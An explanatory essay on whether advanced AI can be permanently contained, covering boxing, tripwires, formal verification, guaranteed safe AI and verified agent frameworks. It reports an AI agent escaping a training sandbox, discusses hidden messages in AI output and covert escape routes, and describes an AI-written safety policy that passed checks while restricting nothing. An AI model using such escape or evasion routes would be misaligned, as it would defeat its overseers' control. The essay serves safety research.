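# Can advanced AI be contained permanently, and who has to prove it?

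## What would it mean to contain an advanced AI permanently?

AI containment is the attempt to limit what an artificial intelligence can affect by using external barriers meant to hold whatever the system's goals are. Examples include running the AI on a computer with no network connection and using a program that inspects every command it issues and blocks the dangerous ones. Constraint is a broader term that covers both these barriers and the limits developers build into an AI, for instance by training it to have no inclination to do harm. The debate is about advanced AI, which outperforms people at most intellectual work, and often about superintelligence, which far exceeds the best human minds.

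A constraint is permanent if it holds for as long as the AI or its successors exist, with no planned end. Few engineers promise this. A nuclear reactor's pressure vessel, for example, has a design life, and its operators expect to retire it. Including successors makes the promise harder to keep, because an AI that writes software may rewrite itself or design its replacement, and a barrier that contained the original may not contain its successor.

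The idea of permanently containing an advanced AI predates the technology. In Isaac Asimov's robot stories, engineers program every robot with a few fixed laws, the first of which forbids it to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) point out in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that this scheme assumes programmers are willing and able to install the laws, and that the robots cannot get past them on their own.

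In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered an external limit on AI, a simulated world in which it could develop and from which nothing could leak into ours. He noted that people must observe such a system to get any use out of it, and that observing it lets information out. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took this up as the "AI confinement problem" in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011). He proposed a protocol that he said "might delay" harm, not one that would prevent it permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified the available methods in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and later writers on both sides of the question have kept his classification.

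According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company wants laboratories to show that they have enough safeguards before they pass each threshold.

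### Bostrom's two classes of control

Bostrom divides the methods into capability control, which limits what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* list the main forms of capability control.

Boxing limits the contact between an AI and the world. Developers might keep it on an isolated computer and let it answer questions only with yes or no. Incentive methods reward the AI for cooperating. The operators could hold cryptographic tokens that the AI cannot forge and release one for each task it does properly. Stunting means running the AI on slow hardware or withholding information from it, as when developers train a drug-design system on chemistry but give it no information about computer networks. A strong AI may still infer a great deal from very little. A tripwire is a test that the AI does not know about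 and that triggers a shutdown if the AI fails. The operators might leave what looks like an unguarded internet connection within reach and cut the power if the AI tries to use it.

Motivation selection also comes in four forms, which the legal scholar John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Under direct specification, programmers write the rules down, as Asimov's engineers do. This can go wrong, as in Danaher's example of a robot that takes the duty to prevent harm literally and puts all of humanity into artificial comas. Domesticity gives the AI modest aims within a narrow setting, such as only answering questions correctly. Indirect normativity gives the AI a procedure for working out its own standards, such as doing what people would have wished after thinking long and hard. Augmentation raises the intelligence of a mind whose motives are already acceptable,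 most obviously a human one.

Containment, as used here, is narrower than capability control. It includes boxing, which is supposed to work on an AI with any goals, but excludes rewards, which work only on an AI that wants them. It also excludes motivation selection, though that is still a form of constraint. Bostrom holds that any capability control or motivation selection must be in place before an AI becomes superintelligent. Danaher explains why in a companion piece on the site of IEET, a technology-ethics institute: afterwards, the AI could have a decisive advantage, and it may be impossible to limit it in any way.

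Capability control and motivation control differ in how long their supporters expect them to last. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) reports general agreement that capability control is at best temporary. On that view, anyone who hopes for permanent containment has to rely mainly on an AI's motives or show that some particular kind of barrier is an exception.

### Four claims about what people can constrain

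"Advanced AI can be contained" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement comes from people reading it differently. It could mean any of these:

- People can constrain some advanced AI.
- People can constrain the advanced AI that companies will actually build.
- People can constrain any advanced AI, whatever its design.
- People can constrain every advanced AI, forever.

Let H(x, t) mean that people can keep system x within its limits at time t. The most ambitious claim on the list is then ∀x ∀t H(x, t), which says that people can keep every system within its limits at all times. To refute it, a critic only has to establish its negation, ∃x ∃t ¬H(x, t), which says that there is at least one system that people cannot keep within its limits at some time. This negation is consistent with ∃x ∀t H(x, t), which says that people can keep some other system within its limits forever. For example,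 a proof that an AI which rewrites itself without restriction will eventually get out of any box would not show whether people can contain an AI with a fixed program that reads protein sequences and answers yes or no.

Yampolskiy's own argument has this structure. He grants that a static program for playing tic-tac-toe is "in every sense fully controllable", but such a program is nowhere near advanced AI, so it does not support even the most modest claim on the list. He then concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution there would also work for the easier cases. This reasoning is sound, but it does not extend to impossibility: if the hardest case has no solution, the easier ones may still have one, and Yampolskiy leaves them for future work. He connects the worst case to practice by claiming that technical progress will eventually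 force people to face it. That is a forecast about what companies will build, and no theorem about the worst case can establish it.

To refute the modest claim, a critic would have to show that no advanced AI can be contained. Rudnick (2019) attempts this for superintelligence in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and Rudnick says that whoever limits what it can do must be at least as intelligent as it is. An AI limited by a human would therefore not be a superintelligence, so Rudnick concludes that control is logically impossible, like a married bachelor.

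The argument depends on the premise about limiting, and Rudnick raises a counterexample to it. The parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* takes over an ant's muscles and makes it climb and bite down on a leaf, though the ant is the more intelligent of the two. Rudnick responds by restricting the premise to superintelligences, which excludes the counterexample but also removes the general principle that made the premise plausible. The restricted premise is very close to the conclusion that Rudnick set out to prove.

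One reason to make the most ambitious claim, that any advanced AI can be contained whatever its design, is that a single failure may be enough. Yampolskiy quotes a "global version" of the control problem that covers all advanced AI, because even one escaped system would pose a threat. The worry is reasonable, but it applies only to systems that somebody builds. If companies built only the kinds of AI that people can contain, the world would be safe from escapes even if other designs were impossible to contain. Ensuring that companies did so would be a problem of law and enforcement as much as of computer science.

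Some critics rely on a premise broad enough to cover those systems too. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) presents, as an opposing view, the premise that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. The paper concedes that if this is true, safety through control is ultimately futile. The claim that such flaws always exist and the claim that a superintelligent agent will always find them each need their own evidence. The premise also covers only "sufficiently" complex systems, so a barrier might be simple enough to have no such flaw. Some researchers are now trying to build such barriers.

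### Three strengths of assurance

The same sentence about containment can also mean something stronger or weaker. The strongest claim is that a certain harm is impossible. A weaker one is that the harm has at most a stated probability, and the weakest is that nobody has seen the harm so far. Here, "guarantee" refers only to the first two kinds of claim, made under listed assumptions.

*Containment Verification* (2026) describes a way to guarantee that an AI cannot take certain actions. A layer of ordinary software stands between the AI and the outside world and accepts only actions from a short list. If the list contains only "read this file" and "write to that one", the AI has no way to request a network connection, however well it has planned its escape. The paper therefore claims that a more capable AI gains no advantage against the modelled boundary. This assumes that the running program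 matches the mathematical description used in the proof, and that the description includes every route that exists in reality. The guarantee fails if the list includes a general-purpose command line. The proof is valuable, but it rules out only a set of effects at one boundary. It does not cover the content of what the AI writes, so an AI could persuade its operator to do something foolish without breaking any rule.

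A weaker standard is to bound the probability of failure. An engineer might claim that a barrier has at most one chance in a million of failing in a year, given certain assumptions about the hardware and the staff. The claim has to include the period, because one in a million per year is a much weaker promise than one in a million ever. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no single program can decide for every program whether it will harm people, but they still allow for this kind of assurance. They write that, in the best case, the error rate in judging machines harmful is arbitrarily small but above zero. Yampolskiy accepts that people can have "Safer AI" but denies that this is sufficient where the survival of humanity is at stake. So the two sides could agree on every theorem and still disagree about whether a very small risk is acceptable.

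Even if no agent has ever left a sandbox and nobody has seen harm, an agent could still leave later. The sandbox's record is evidence about the systems and conditions it covers, but a more capable AI is a new condition, and Bostrom does not think that developers can rely on watching how an AI behaves.

Claims about containment differ in strength, and an objection to one may not apply to another. In an interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises, Yampolskiy likens permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. But a law of physics rules out perpetual motion, and none of the premises in the reconstruction is a comparable law against lasting barriers. "No bugs" is also a stricter requirement than containment needs, since a bug matters to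 containment only if it opens a way out. Even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, that doesn't contradict a developer who claims a one-in-a-million yearly risk for one particular system over the next five years. The developer's claim, however, gives no reassurance to someone worried about the next century.

### Burden and standard of proof

The burden of proof is the duty to support a claim or lose by default. Who has this burden becomes important when neither side can settle the question. The standard of proof is how strong the support must be to meet the burden.

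Suppose a warehouse burns down and prosecutors charge its owner with arson. The prosecutors have the burden of proof, so if they bring no evidence, the owner goes free without having to offer a defense. Their standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt, so a jury that thinks the owner probably did it but has a real doubt must acquit. If the insurer then refuses to pay the owner's claim because of the same suspected arson, it has to show in civil court only that arson is more likely than not. The owner may well lose there on the same evidence that led to the acquittal, without either court having made a mistake.

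Arguments about AI seldom have a judge to set the burden and standard of proof in advance. If nobody can show whether a given constraint will hold or fail, the system stays off when the developer bears the burden and runs when the critic does. Yampolskiy puts the burden on those who assume that control is possible, and OpenAI's proposal would put it on laboratories at each new threshold. The standard of proof can also decide the outcome. If developers had to show that harm is impossible, none of them could switch on a useful system. If a clean record were enough, all of them would pass on the first day, because their systems would not yet have had time to cause harm.

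## Can an advanced AI be built so that its safety is proved?

The most ambitious case for permanently constraining AI rests on mathematical proof. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Even a superintelligence cannot find the largest prime number, because there isn't one. If engineers could prove that escape from some machine is impossible in the same sense, greater intelligence would not help an AI escape. The theorem would remain true indefinitely, although the machine it describes may deteriorate.

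Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, propose using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise written specification. Engineers have used it for decades, but mostly on chips and small critical programs, because finding the proofs took so much expert labour. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to take over that labour. They argue that people could use an AI's proofs without trusting the AI, because a proof can be much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python. The AI could write both the program and the proof, provided that people kept control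 of the checker.

Intermediate claims may make the search for a safety proof more manageable. If a proof involves 40 yes-or-no choices, a blind search has to cover 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion. An intermediate claim that splits the proof into two halves of 20 choices each cuts this to 2²⁰ + 2²⁰, about two million. Good programmers usually know such claims already, since they can explain why each part of their code works. No method can settle the safety of every possible program, but this plan needs proofs only for programs that engineers design with a proof in mind.

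Hardware would enforce the requirement for a safety proof. In the 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys stated rules, so that a computer can check the proof before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical devices. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Without safety proofs, the chips would not run the AI program, the DNA synthesizer would not process the order, and the drones would not take off.

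The AI would need a proof as well, and Tegmark and Omohundro think that large neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They would use neural networks to discover useful algorithms and then translate these into ordinary code. This is the most speculative step in the plan. They concede that an AI may need roughly human-level ability before it can put everything it knows into code, and that some researchers think this would be too late. Alternatively, they suggest, a second AI could examine the first one's network and extract the algorithms.

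They also call their approach the only path to controllable AI, and they support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that whatever is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They reason that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful AI may find that way. This inference works for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. If the description is partial, the lack of a proof shows only that a violation is consistent with the description, and it may still be impossible on the real machine. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. A barrier without a known proof may therefore still hold, though the missing proof is a reason to worry.

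### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose seventeen co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a more general design. The AI can be of any kind and does not itself have to be provably safe, because a separate mechanism must establish that each action it proposes is acceptable before the action is carried out.

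That mechanism has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier guarantees that the AI, or its proposed output, satisfies the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that outsiders can check.

The world model, the specification and the verifier can each be more or less rigorous. A weak world model is a black-box simulator trained on data. A better one is a causal model that human experts have audited, and a still better one is an abstraction that engineers have proved faithful to the laws of physics. A specification can be as loose as an English sentence that another AI interprets, or as demanding as a complete account of everything people might want in every context. Dalrymple and colleagues list eleven levels of verifier, which start with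 no guarantee and rise through ad hoc tests and automated attacks. They regard only the top three as strong. At the lowest of these, the verifier searches the possible cases and can calculate how much it has left uncovered. The next level provides a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. At the top level, the proof of that limit is also short enough for people to read.

A small example shows what each part contributes. Suppose an AI runs the pump that fills a rooftop water tank, and the building's owner wants it to pump when electricity is cheap. The specification is that the tank must always hold between 10 and 100 litres. The world model is one equation,

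V′ = V + p − d,

where V is the number of litres in the tank now, V′ the number a minute later, p the amount the pump adds in that minute and d the amount the residents draw. The pump can add between 0 and 5 litres. Nobody can predict when the residents will shower, so the model includes no forecast of it and only assumes that d is somewhere between 0 and 3.

The verifier checks each proposed p against two worst cases. It requires V + p ≤ 100, in case nobody draws any water, and V + p − 3 ≥ 10, in case the residents draw as much as they can. With 98 litres in the tank, the AI may add 2 litres but not 4. If it proposes 4, a simple backup controller switches the pump off. If the level is within its limits now, any approved action keeps it there for the next minute, so by induction a level that starts within the limits always stays there. An approved action always exists, since the pump can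 add 3 litres when the tank is at its minimum and stay off when it is full. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof doesn't depend on why it proposes an action.

The guarantee has no end date, but it covers only the equation that models the tank, not the tank itself. If a pipe bursts and drains 8 litres a minute, then even with the pump at full power, a tank holding 12 litres will hold 9 after one minute, although the proof contains no mistake. If the gauge sticks at 50 litres, the verifier will approve actions suited to a half-full tank while the real one overflows. If bacteria get into the water, the system can meet its specification while the residents fall ill.

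Even when a proof cannot rule out failure, it may still limit the probability of failure. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step lasts a minute, a year has 525,600 steps. The guaranteed probability of getting through the year safely is then only 59% if ε is one in a million, and 99.95% if ε is one in a billion. They also suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which its operators must verify it again or shut it down.

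### Does the proof reach the real world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argues that proofs concern systems of symbols and that their certainty does not carry over to the physical world. He says physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of rules for deriving the effects of an AI's actions, and that human behaviour is even harder to predict. Omohundro replies that the fundamental laws of physics are known for all ordinary conditions. He says the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything outside extreme settings such as black holes, and that each branch of engineering has working models based on them.

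Omohundro may be right about the laws of physics, but Dickson's objection still holds if we can't get usable predictions from them. Nobody can calculate from particle physics what a new virus will do to a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Errors in the laws themselves are a lesser worry. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. But Newton's laws remained accurate enough for building bridges after Einstein corrected them, and Dalrymple and colleagues would have the specification require the system to stay within the conditions where current theories are accurate.

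Nora Ammann has a better answer to Dickson. Another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, she now directs a research programme on the subject at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. She points out that a world model has to be correct but need not be exact. The tank's equation, for example, doesn't describe how residents shower, but it allows for anything they might do as long as they draw no more than 3 litres a minute. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation.

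The two sides have debated this using the example of machines that synthesize DNA. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove such a machine safe, because predicting whether a sequence is dangerous would mean simulating a whole body at the level of molecules. Omohundro answers that the machine could be limited to a list of sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Ammann would compare each protein in a proposed virus with the proteins on the surface of human cells and block any sequence that might help the virus enter them, though this would also block some useful gene therapies.

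Omohundro's list is a good way to prove that the machine makes only approved sequences, but the proof would not show that those sequences are harmless. That judgment is left to the board. Ammann's test addresses more of the biology, but it needs reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it covers only one kind of danger. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a safe synthesizer to reject sequences that could help someone make toxic chemicals, and a poison does not have to enter cells the way a virus does.

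Over-approximation works for the tank because the residents affect it through a single number with a known range, but an AI that advises people can affect them in countless ways. A model that included every possible reaction to a piece of advice would include disastrous ones, so the verifier would have to reject all advice. Dickson's objection therefore holds for human behaviour in general.

He also objects that data about the present state of the world are too poor to support a proof. Ammann's reply is stronger here, because a model that works with ranges does not need exact starting values. If the tank's gauge is accurate to within 2 litres, the verifier can treat a reading of 97 as anything from 95 to 99 and allow no more than 1 litre of pumping. This requires a known limit on the gauge's error, and there is no such limit if the gauge sticks. Tegmark and Omohundro list provably valid sensors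 as an unsolved problem.

The broadest objection is that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. Ammann grants this but replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. That is a good reason to prefer explicit models to implicit ones, but the guarantee still holds only if the assumptions are true. Ammann would also add a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a backup system if they diverge. This helps when there is time to react, as with a slow leak, but it is too late if the AI has already released a pathogen.

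A proof's trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to apply to the real system. For the tank, this includes the gauge, the valve and the chip that runs the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Anyone who receives a proof also needs to know that it is for the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests using cryptographic signatures to show this, but accepts that people would still have to trust the hardware.

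### Is the guarantee about the dangerous systems?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds likes formal tools and attended the workshop where the guaranteed safe AI paper took shape, but he does not believe its central claims. He objects, among other things, that the weights of a large AI model, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are far too complicated to reason about. Ammann largely agrees and says that the approach does not try to reason about them. Omohundro likewise describes a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The neural network may compute anything, but it must deliver its solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification.

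Using a gatekeeper answers the objection by giving up part of the original aim. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro pictured a world in which the only advanced AI deployed is proof-carrying code. With a gatekeeper, the AI can remain an unverified neural network, and only its output is guaranteed. That output could still carry hidden messages, so Ammann proposes requiring a further proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This would work for a question with a unique solution, such as the shortest route between two depots if there are no ties, but not for a request for an essay.

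Hatfield-Dodds also objects that advocates describe closed, well-understood settings when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI when arguing that they are necessary. Ammann concedes much of this. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety, and she does not present it as a solution to all AI risk. She recommends it for tasks such as managing electricity grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Verified software could also make critical infrastructure much harder for an AI to attack.

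Those are good reasons to fund the work, but they do not answer Hatfield-Dodds on the point that matters most for permanent constraint, because a company with a verified grid controller may also run an unverified general-purpose assistant. His objection that a real guarantee would make runtime monitoring pointless is less fair. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and a monitor checks whether it is. His remark does show that "guaranteed" is too strong a word for what the method delivers.

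Finally, he calls the whole idea vaporware and asks for a demonstration. The paper was less than a year old when he wrote this. Its defenders could cite an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which expert attackers failed to break formally verified flight-control software, including software for a manned helicopter. But that was conventional software, which human specialists had verified at great expense.

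### What AI-written proofs had achieved by late 2026

The work needed to prove software correct has been falling quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals, gives two examples from when humans wrote the proofs. The core of the seL4 operating system, with 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years to verify. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

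Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*. They apply to the compiled code, which is what a computer executes, so users do not have to trust the compiler to preserve the properties. The work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

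AI can also verify difficult algorithms. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, verified more than thirty algorithms from the scientific literature, with human review. It used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove each program correct as its author writes it. One of the algorithms was the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, which determines whether a network stays connected after losing any two of its nodes.

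AI models' success at producing verified programs depends heavily on the language and the task. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, models had to produce a verified program from the specification alone. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the share of tasks solved by at least one tested model: 82.2% in Dafny, 44.3% in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 26.8% in Lean, where the user has to spell out more of each proof. The best single model solved 30.9% of the Verus tasks. By June 2026, *AxDafny* (2026) had reached 92.7% on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 problems.

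These figures measure how often the verifier accepts a program, but an accepted program can still be useless. *AxDafny* verified programs for 52 out of 100 medium-difficulty tasks in a harder set of programming-contest problems. When its developers ran those 52 programs on the contest's own tests, 6 passed. Verification had not caught that another 44 would run out of time and 2 would run out of memory.

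Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found a wider gap. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method for generating verified code, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs on a standard set of simple tasks. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs didn't state what their output should be, so the verifier had confirmed, for example, that the program would finish running, but not that it would give the right answer. Only 1.9% referred to anything in a separate specification. This last measure is slightly too strict, because a program can include a good requirement of its own, but the missing statements account for most of the gap.

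The same team had first noticed the problem while building its own system, in which AI agents write the specification as well as the program. The finished system accepts a program only if its proof refers to the specification, yet between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests. In a simplified example from the paper, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification. Vempaty and colleagues report that the system succeeded in 7.8% of attempts on VeriContest, a benchmark of contest problems, when it had to produce the specification, the program and the proof. The best earlier result they cite is 5.5%, for GPT-5.5. The drop from above 80% on the Dafny benchmarks is very large, though the comparison is rough because the VeriContest problems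 are harder.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has changed course because of progress in AI. It set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems behind a mathematical gatekeeper, and to build agreement that powerful AI should only be deployed that way. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's first director, David Dalrymple, explained the decision to cancel an £18 million competition for specialized machine-learning work. He expected ordinary commercial models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later also dropped a second round of applications to physical systems. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

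The programme now concentrates on tools for AI-written proofs and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new security projects, which share £22 million and whose aims include containing AI agents. The call for proposals sets out eight-week cycles in which each team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break it. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and ARIA has not yet announced results from them. Earlier grants have produced groundwork. ARIA's project list includes 22 teams working out mathematical languages for world models and specifications, and a group studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built models of its processes. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly say that he is still waiting for a demonstration of a gatekeeper controlling an advanced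 AI in the physical world.

### Writing the specification

AI has made proofs much easier to find, and people can check them without trusting the AI that found them. Specifications and world models can't be checked in the same way. A program can verify a proof that a system meets a requirement, but only someone who knows what people want can judge whether the requirement is right. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". In the revised ARIA plan, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, what people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and world models.

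Safety is harder to specify for a more general AI. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could forbid the AI to give advice that it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. They could instead measure something that usually accompanies harm, such as user complaints, but an AI strongly optimized to reduce complaints might learn to give advice whose damage appears only years later. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult, because different preferences can produce exactly the same choices, and more data will not always tell them apart.

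Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what an AI should do, and that AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Finding such cases is safer than suggesting specifications, because a person can judge a concrete case. If an AI writes the specification and nobody examines it closely, the untrusted system regains influence over the one part of the process that the proof cannot correct. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want people to stay in charge of specifications, with AI as an assistant.

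Some important requirements are easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues add AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. These requirements could constrain an AI whatever its goals, because they restrict a machine or a channel and do not refer to human welfare. Neither paper offers a specification that a verifier could use for a requirement such as "don't drive humanity extinct".

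## Can the container be proved secure if the AI cannot be trusted?

When a requirement restricts only a machine or a channel, engineers can prove that a barrier meets it without knowing anything about the AI behind the barrier. Similarly, a pressure relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever made the pressure rise, so its designer does not need to know everything that can go wrong in the boiler. In software, according to the seL4 project, its verified operating-system kernel lets critical applications run safely alongside untrusted ones. The proofs cover the isolation between programs, so they hold whatever the untrusted programs contain.

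In *Containment Verification*, Royce Moon of the company Enclave Intelligence and Lav Varshney of Stony Brook University apply this idea to the agent framework, the software layer between an AI agent and the outside world. They represent the AI as a procedure with no contents. They give the verifier only the type of value the procedure returns, so it has to allow for any action in the framework's vocabulary at any moment.

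### A barrier with three actions

Suppose an AI sorts a company's documents. It can ask to read a file, write a file, or send a message. The company wants it to write to only one folder and never send messages. The barrier returns the contents of any file the AI asks to read, saves a file only if its destination is in that folder, and ignores every request to send a message.

We can prove by induction that no message ever goes out. The number of messages sent starts at 0, and none of the AI's three possible actions changes it. Reading or writing a file sends no message, even if the barrier refuses to save the file, and the barrier ignores requests to send. The number is therefore still 0 after any number of actions in any order, whatever the AI's reasons for choosing them. Testing every sequence of just 20 actions would take 3²⁰ runs, about 3.5 billion, and would not prove that no sequence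 of 21 sends a message.

This proof is about a description made up of one number and three rules, but the real program also has to handle file names, error messages and a log. Moon and Varshney connect the two by forward simulation, which means showing that every step the program takes has a matching step in the description. In the example, a state of the program matches the number k if the log records exactly k sent messages. If a programmer adds a feature that emails the manager a copy of every saved file, writing a file also sends a message. No rule for writing in the description does that, so the verifier rejects the proof.

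### The theorem and what it has verified

In words, the theorem is that a program is safe for every sequence of actions if a simple description of it is safe for every sequence of actions and the description can match, step by step, everything the program does. To put this in symbols, write m –a/e→ m′ for a step of the description in which the AI chooses action a, the effect on the outside is e, and the state changes from m to m′. Write s –a/f→ s′ for a step of the program. Let Φ be the safety policy for the description and Π the policy for the program. R(m, s) means that two states match, and Q(e, f) that two effects match. The theorem assumes that:

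- Φ(m, a, e, m′) holds at every step the description can reach, whatever actions the AI chooses.
- R(m₀, s₀) holds for the starting states.
- If R(m, s) and s –a/f→ s′, there are e and m′ such that m –a/e→ m′, Q(e, f) and R(m′, s′).
- For any such pair of matching steps, Φ(m, a, e, m′) implies Π(s, a, f, s′).

It follows that Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) holds for every i ≥ 0, whatever chooses the actions.

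In any run, the program and the description start in matching states. Whenever their states match, the description can take the same action as the program and end in a matching state again, so it can follow the whole run. The description is safe for all sequences of actions, so each of its steps is safe, and that safety carries over to the program's matching step. This holds for every step i, so in theory the guarantee is permanent.

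Only a corollary covers the outside world. If every effect the running system can have on its surroundings corresponds to some modelled effect f, then every real effect obeys Π. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, meaning that the AI can affect the outside only through the barrier. They assume it without proving it.

They applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, with an interface that has four kinds of action. They used the verifier Dafny to prove that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list and never exceeds a set number of steps. Claude models wrote the specification and the proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. Larger frameworks, with dozens of kinds of action, remain future work.

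One of Moon and Varshney's tests shows how such a proof can succeed without protecting anything. The agent in this test looks up documents and should open only those on an approved list. An AI wrote the safety policy from a template that had a record of tool calls but no record of opened documents. When the AI could see the program's code, it left the record of tool calls empty. The policy required every recorded call to be on the approved list, which was true because there were no recorded calls, and the specification passed all three automated quality checks. When Moon and Varshney hid the code, the AI used the tool-call record to stand for opened documents, so the policy restricted what the agent could open. Hiding the code helped in this test, but the automated checks could not distinguish the useful policy from the ineffective one, so someone still has to read the policy.

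### What the proof takes for granted

The computer scientist John Rushby introduced the idea of a trusted base in 1981, according to the survey *QED at Large* (2020). The trusted base that Moon and Varshney give for their verified framework contains:

- the safety policy, which has to forbid everything that people need it to forbid;
- the definitions of which states and effects in the description match those in the program;
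- effect exclusivity;
- the small unverified piece of code that converts the AI's raw output into one of the allowed kinds of action;
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The AI, its training and its instructions are not on the list, which is the method's main attraction. But the verifier can detect only one of the three kinds of failure that Moon and Varshney identify. Dafny rejects the proof if the program does not match its description, but reports success even if some effect bypasses the barrier or the policy omits something that matters. In the document-sorting example, the company would have to check for itself that no backup program copies the folder to an outside server.

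The guarantee also doesn't cover bugs in the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a conventional sandbox. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents and proves properties of its policy rules in the proof language Lean. Those proofs likewise protect a real computer only if every component in the monitor's trusted base works correctly. These components include the operating system's kernel, the software that traces each command, the temporary file system where commands first run, the network proxy, the program that infers what a command has done, and Lean's proof checker, compiler and runtime.

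A verified kernel would shorten this list, but its proofs also depend on assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code, which people have reviewed by hand but not proved correct. The project also assumes that the hardware works as described and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Its proof that secrets do not leak excludes leaks through timing.

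Experience with the verified compiler CompCert suggests that these lists are the right place to look for faults. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports that users have found many orders of magnitude fewer bugs in it than in ordinary compilers. The bugs they did find were in the specification and in unproved parts, mostly in the last stage, which prints the assembly instructions. This is good evidence that proofs work where they apply, and that the trusted base can be larger than people expect.

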